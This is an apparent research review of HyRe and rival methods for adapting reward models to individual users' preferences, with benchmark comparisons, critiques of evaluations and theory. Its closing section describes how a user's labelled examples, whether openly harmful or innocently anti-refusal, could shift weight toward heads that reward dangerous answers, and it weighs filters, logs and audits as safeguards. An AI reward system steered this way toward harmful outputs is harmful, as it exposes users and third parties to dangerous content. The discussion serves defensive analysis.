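The "single model" must be one head, since both 2B base models score far higher than 59%. A typical head is therefore inaccurate on its own. The frozen prior networks randomly shift each head's scores, and these errors largely cancel when the heads vote. Voting adds about 25 points, and 40 labels add another 4. Weighting by confidence works badly, which is further evidence that the size of a head's scores is a weak indicator of whether the head is right.

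The convex-optimization method comes from Shahhosseini, Hu and Pham (2022). It looks for the weights that make the combined prediction fit the labels best, which HyRe's update does not aim to do. With 40 labels, it was still 3.2 points behind HyRe, which supports the researchers' preference for a cruder rule when labels are scarce. But with one label, HyRe was 0.6 points behind this method, which contradicts their statement that HyRe beats all earlier methods with one to five labels.

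All these figures measure how well a model ranks pairs of responses that someone else has written, but in practice a reward model has to pick or shape new responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticizes personalization research for treating ranking accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the personalized result. It finds that simply putting examples of the user's preferences into the language model's prompt beats published methods when the evaluation covers the whole process from labels to responses.

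The HyRe researchers tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The uniform ensemble reached 61.4%. One label lowered this to 60.0%, and 16 labels raised it to 63.5%. The first label also lowered the newer 2B model's score on RewardBench. The 2.1-point gain from 16 labels is useful but small, and it was measured on a summarization task rather than one reader's preferences.

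### Judges that the researchers could control

None of the language datasets reveals whether the heads resemble different judges, so the researchers built an artificial case in which they knew the judges exactly. Each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ between 0 and 1. Each judge has two personal coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and answers "yes" when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0$$

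The researchers trained an ensemble on the judges' conflicting answers. A few labels were then enough to adapt it to a judge whose answers were not in the training data. The average of the heads matched the average judge, while individual heads had sharp boundaries between "yes" and "no" that differed from one another.

The result shows that reweighting can find an unfamiliar judge among varied heads, but not that the heads learned their variety from the judges. Flipping the sign of both of a judge's coefficients gives an equally likely judge with the opposite answer to every input. Pooled over many judges, the answers are therefore 50% "yes" for any input, and without the judges' names they look like coin flips. As in the 60/40 example, the loss pulls every head toward the pooled share, so the sharp boundaries must come mostly from the frozen prior networks. This is consistent with the researchers'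 plots, where a larger prior scale made the boundaries sharper.

Coverage is also easy here. Only the direction of $(w_1, w_2)$ affects a judge's answers, so one number fully describes a judge, and a hundred varied functions will include a close match for most judges. People's preferences among long texts differ in far more ways, and a hundred random variations may miss the differences that matter.

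### Where the labels add nothing, and where fine-tuning wins

The researchers also tested HyRe outside language-model preferences, on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital or another part of the world. On one of these datasets, Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor. Reweighting raised accuracy on it from 71.5% to 75.2%, but the reported spreads, 3.4 and 5.3 points, are comparable to the gain, so this one result is suggestive at best. Another method, LISA, reached 77.1%, but it requires labels showing which hospital each training image came from.

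On four other WILDS datasets, reweighting had practically no effect:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Uniform ensemble | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon reviews, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW satellite images, worst region | 31.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam animal photos, F1 score | 30.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The heads still helped a little, since the uniform ensemble beat ordinary training on all four. The researchers suggest that some changes of source make the task no more ambiguous than it was in the training data, which leaves no extra ambiguity for the labels to resolve. This is reasonable, but a developer would like to know in advance which kind of change to expect. Measuring how much the heads disagree on unlabelled data would partly help. If they all agree, reweighting can't help, but if they disagree, it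 may still not help, because they may all be wrong in different ways.

The benefit of reweighting also depended on the target in three regression problems in the 2024 version. The researchers trained on typical cases and tested on cases with unusually high or low inputs. Reweighting the shared-base ensemble reduced the error by 5% on a dataset about buildings' energy efficiency, and by less than 1% on the other two.

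HyRe also loses its advantage over fine-tuning as labels accumulate. On Camelyon17, the researchers gave both methods the same 4, 8, 16 or 32 labelled images. HyRe did better with 4 and 8, but fine-tuning eventually overtook it. The same happened on an artificial task. Every training input was a list of five numbers, all positive for one class and all negative for the other. The test inputs mixed positive and negative numbers, and a randomly drawn linear rule decided the class. The training data give almost no information about how to weigh the five numbers against each other, so a few labels are valuable, and HyRe used them better than fine-tuning until there were many.

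The researchers describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. HyRe can only mix existing heads, which helps when labels are few but prevents it from learning a rule that no mix can express. Fine-tuning can change the functions themselves. The difference shows on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where HyRe scores 57.7% and fine-tuning scores 73.3%.

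## Other ways to serve differing preferences, and how HyRe compares

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, or ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a city should ban cars from its center. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of views the public finds acceptable (the Overton window), gives all the reasonable positions in one answer. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as a shopkeeper's or a cyclist's. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would, so if 60% of residents favor a ban, 60% of its answers do too.

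HyRe is a tool for steerable pluralism because it reweights its heads to fit a single target, described by the labels. It provides no way to choose whose labels to use when several people must share one answer. Suppose two users label the same ten pairs and disagree on every one. Each head then makes exactly ten errors on the combined 20 labels, so HyRe returns to weighting all the heads equally.

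Mixed labels do no such damage when the targets are compatible, because one head can then be good at both. No head can do that for two users who disagree. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* reports a test that mixed pairs of math solutions with pairs about harmless requests that sound dangerous. When math made up only 10% of the labels, accuracy on math was 98.9%, compared with 99.7% with math labels alone and 72.6% with no math labels.

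### Where the candidate rewards come from

HyRe gets its candidate scoring functions from random priors and pooled labels. Most competing methods also score a response with a weighted sum of several functions, but they get those functions in other ways.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models. If a reward model's last layer is linear, every possible taste corresponds to a direction in the space of the backbone's output vectors. For each training pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a head. The method keeps the top 100 heads and weights them with HyRe's exponential rule, using average cross-entropy instead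 of the error count.

This procedure hardly uses the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, but PCA uses the average of $zz^\top$, which stays the same. Apart from a centering step, the heads therefore depend on how responses differ, not on which ones people preferred. Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an approximate derivation that ends in $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is that average, $\lambda$ is positive and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Working out the constant gives $c = -1/4$, which makes $w = 0$ the only solution, so the case for principal components has to rest on experiments.

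Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. A small network, the router, reads the prompt and gives each head $k$ a share $f_k(x)$. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big)$$

HyRe adds up the heads' separate losses, whereas MiCRo uses the loss of their combined prediction. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer short answers. Suppose one head, with a share of about 60%, gives the short answer a 99% chance, and another, with a share of about 40%, gives it 1%. Together they predict 60% and reach the lowest possible loss, 0.67. MiCRo thus removes the penalty that HyRe's training puts on one-sided heads. It does not favor them in this example, since two identical heads at 60% do equally well. Specialized heads lower the loss only where the prompt helps predict which taste applies, or where a single head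 is too simple to fit the data.

In a second stage, MiCRo trains a router to pick suitable heads based on the prompt and an added description of what the user wants. The router learns from 50 labelled pairs per criterion, with targets computed by the Hedge rule. After that, a new user needs to supply only a description.

LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires training labels grouped by user. It learns a shared set of basis rewards and a list of weights for each training user, so it keeps a basis reward if that reward helps explain how users differ. For a new user, the basis stays fixed and only the weights change. LoRe chooses these weights to minimize the loss of the combined score, while HyRe's rule does not take that loss into account.

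Two methods from 2026 adapt to each user by further learning. Meta Reward Modeling, presented in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), again computes a reward as a weighted sum, here of just two base functions. Its innovation is to learn good starting weights. In training, the method takes one gradient step on 10% of a user's labels, tests the result on the other 90%, and adjusts the starting weights and base functions so that such a step improves predictions more. Users whose preferences the adapted model still predicts badly count for more in training.

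Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, change part of the language model itself. Each labelled pair adds

$$\eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

to one of the model's weight matrices. Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a learned direction associated with higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Responses that resemble the chosen ones then tend to score higher. The formula is explicit, so adaptation needs no backpropagation.

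The simplest alternative is to put the user's labelled pairs in the prompt. Wang and colleagues were reacting to a weakness of this approach. When they reversed the labels to describe a user with the opposite taste, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. In HyRe, reversing the labels changes the weights by design. A head that made $L$ errors on $N$ labels makes $N - L$ on the reversed ones, so the heads with the most weight become those with the least.

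HyRe scored higher than prompting on DoNotAnswer, the test of declining requests. With an 8-billion-parameter model, HyRe reached 71.3%, while GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 64.7% with ten examples in its prompt. But HyRe was already more accurate without examples, and adding them raised its accuracy by 13 points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o-mini.

The methods also differ in the data they need:

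| Method | Labels needed for training | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| HyRe | Pooled | A few labelled pairs |
| Decomposed Reward Models | Pooled | A few labelled pairs |
| MiCRo | Pooled, plus some with descriptions | A description |
| LoRe | Grouped by user | Labelled pairs |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Grouped by user | Labelled pairs |
| Test-time training | Grouped by user | Labelled pairs |

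Most public preference datasets do not record who gave which label, so HyRe's modest requirements are a practical advantage.

### HyRe's rule on other heads

Shen and colleagues tested HyRe on two datasets that judge responses by named attributes. One, called RPR, has nine, including clarity, scientific rigor and humor. The other, HelpSteer2, has five, including correctness and verbosity. The researchers pooled the pairs from all attributes, left out those on which every attribute agreed, and trained heads on a frozen backbone with 3 billion parameters. HyRe then received 16 labelled test examples per attribute. The average accuracies were:

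| Method | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| HyRe | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| MiCRo with its router | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| HyRe's rule on MiCRo's heads | 89.7% | 78.8% |

HyRe gained little on RPR and lost 3 points on HelpSteer2. But its update rule got the highest score on both benchmarks when applied to MiCRo's heads, so the weak part of HyRe was its heads.

For RPR, the gap of 21.5 points between HyRe and its weighting rule applied to MiCRo's heads can be roughly broken down using the scores of the best heads, which the researchers picked for each attribute with the test labels. These averaged 76.3% for HyRe and 92.1% for MiCRo, so about 16 points of the gap existed before any weighting. The rest arose because the rule scored 8 points below HyRe's best heads but only 2 points below MiCRo's. On humor, HyRe scored 48.5% although one of its heads was right on 96.4%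 of the pairs. Heads with little weight but very large scores may have overridden the good one, but Shen and colleagues do not investigate the failure.

The test sets were small. RPR has 53 test pairs for clarity, and HyRe's 70.27% is 26 correct out of the 37 that remain after removing the 16 used as labels. The 95.56% for MiCRo's heads is 43 correct out of 45, which suggests that the rule used only 8 labels there. If so, it did better on MiCRo's heads with half as many labels.

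A second outside test looks worse for HyRe's heads. Luo and colleagues used five attributes from RPR, with five labels each:

| Method | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| HyRe | 72.1% | 83.2% |
| HyRe's rule on random heads | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Decomposed Reward Models | 90.0% | 93.1% |

When the researchers repeated the adaptation with 20 different sets of labelled pairs, HyRe's accuracy stayed the same to three decimal places. Its heads must have agreed on nearly everything, which is the collapse that the HyRe researchers warn about. On the smaller model, untrained heads pointing in random directions did much better because they differed from one another.

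### Were these fair tests?

Researchers with competing methods ran both comparisons, and the two teams share several members, so the results are closer to one outside assessment than two. Shen and colleagues' heads also differed from HyRe's originals. They used ten heads on RPR and five on HelpSteer2, instead of a hundred, to match MiCRo, and they describe the heads as linear.

The smaller number of heads probably explains little. In the HyRe paper's test on RewardBench, cutting the ensemble from 100 heads to 10 lowered accuracy with ten labels by 1.2 points, and cutting it to 5 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The heads' linear form could matter more. If the frozen part of a head is linear too, the two parts add up to one linear function, and the prior is only a random starting point. The Bradley-Terry loss of a linear head has no separate local minima, so with enough varied data and training,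 all the heads reach the same solution. In the original design, the frozen and trainable parts have different hidden layers, which makes it harder for one to cancel the other on every input.

The training data also favored MiCRo. It left out the pairs on which all attributes agreed, so it was full of conflicts, and a single reward trained on it was right on only 33% of the pairs about scientific rigor. Most of MiCRo's advantage disappeared when Shen and colleagues trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons. Tested on RPR, the single reward then reached 80.0%, HyRe's best heads 80.1% and MiCRo 81.1%. Choosing the best heads required the test labels, so 80.1% is not a score for HyRe itself.

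### When labels can reveal individual tastes

Shen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of any single reward. Suppose the annotators fall into $K$ groups, each making up at least a share $\rho$ of the population. For a given pair, let $p_k$ be the probability that a member of group $k$ prefers the first response. The average cross-entropy is then at least

$$2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K) + H$$

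where $H$ is the loss that would remain even if one knew each annotator's group. In the 60/40 example, $\rho$ is 0.4, $K$ is 2, the variance is 0.25 and $H$ is zero. The bound is 0.4, and the actual minimum is 0.67.

The published theorem averages each $p_k$ over random pairs of responses before taking the variance. This is a slip, because if both responses are drawn independently from the same language model, the average is 1/2 for every group, so the variance is zero. The proof also works pair by pair, which gives the version above.

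The bound measures how much it helps to know who is asking. It does not show that a mixture trained on anonymous labels would do better, and in the 60/40 example no such mixture can get below 0.67 either.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) considers the case where each label is tied to a known user. It assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features and derives a condition called user diversity, which requires the users' weights to span all the feature directions that can change which response is best. If everyone valued accuracy and brevity in the ratio 2 to 1, for example, their choices would reveal the combined score but not its two parts. Kang proves that under this condition, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. Without it, the losses of every learner in a broad class keep growing,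 at least logarithmically. The theorem assumes a clear gap between the best response and the next. It also assumes a fixed set of users, so it offers no guarantee for a new user with five labels.

Even when a dataset identifies its users, a gain in accuracy may not come from learning each user's own tastes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They then scored each user's held-out pairs twice, once with the user's own weights and once with a randomly chosen other user's. For simulated users with built-in tastes, the user's own weights were 40 points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people, the difference was about zero.

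On Community Alignment, removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For people who were not in the training data, fitting a personal part to five labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared part alone beat the pretrained reward model by about 3 points, and anyone who compared only the full personalized model with the pretrained one would have wrongly credited this gain to personalization. Most of HyRe's reported gains are measured against a base model or a uniform ensemble, so the same mistake is possible there.

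The null result could mean that people don't differ consistently on these prompts, that the frozen backbone doesn't represent their differences, or that there are too few labels. To test the last possibility, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The data are therefore sufficient to detect a strong personal preference, but might not be sufficient to detect a weak one.

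Other results on PRISM agree. When Cai and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward trained on everyone, LoRe scored 63.0% and the single reward 64.4%. Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% with the original version of the backbone and 65.3% with a newer one. On Reddit summaries, where each annotator gave many more labels, LoRe beat the single reward by half a point. Bose and colleagues reported a larger gain on PRISM, with 71.0% for LoRe against 62.5% for the single reward, but Eldagla and colleagues report, after corresponding with them, that a bug in the data preprocessing affected LoRe's figures.

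Cai and colleagues also report that accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was 38%. Much of this low accuracy could be due to chance. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 37%.

The attributes in RPR are much easier to tell apart than these people. One of MiCRo's heads ranks every clarity pair correctly but only a third of the creativity pairs, while another correctly ranks 9% of the clarity pairs and 86% of the creativity pairs. HyRe's rule works well when both the targets and the heads differ this sharply.

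### Limits on what a user can ask for

A reward model that adapts to a user's examples will also adapt to harmful ones. HyRe's ensemble already contains heads that would suit a user who gives harmful examples. On the RewardBench subset about refusing dangerous requests, the best head was 93 points more accurate than the worst, so the worst scored the dangerous answer higher at least 93% of the time. If a user labels ten such pairs and always chooses the dangerous answer, a head that matches all ten labels ends up with 22,000 times the weight of one that matches none.

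The HyRe researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest that developers filter the labelled examples for known harmful content, restrict the kinds of feedback users may give, and log the examples and weights for later audits.

Filtering and restrictions would stop the crude attack above, but they would not catch a user whose examples are all innocent yet favor the same heads. For instance, someone who always prefers a direct answer to a needless refusal may raise the weight of heads that also reward answering dangerous requests. Logs help reconstruct what happened, but usually only afterward, and a hundred weights are hard to interpret when nobody knows what each head rewards. Luo and colleagues' method can produce thousands of heads. They did not examine each one either, and they warn that some may capture harmful preferences.

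Shen and colleagues propose testing each head on safety datasets before any user arrives, and switching off any head that gives unusually high scores to responses that annotators rejected. People would also read the responses that each head scores highest. The same procedure would work for HyRe. If all the remaining heads prefer the safe response in a pair, then every weighting of them does too, whatever labels the user supplies.

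But an audit measures average accuracy on known examples. A head can be right on 95% of the audit pairs and still be wrong on the requests a particular user cares about, and that user's labels can shift weight toward such heads. Strict masking would also hurt HyRe, because its individual heads are often inaccurate and their errors cancel only when the heads are combined.

None of these safeguards sets a limit that holds regardless of the user's labels. A developer could add one by keeping a harmlessness score outside the ensemble and rejecting every response that scores below a fixed threshold. Someone would still have to choose that threshold for users who disagree about it, and HyRe cannot make that choice because it fits one user at a time.
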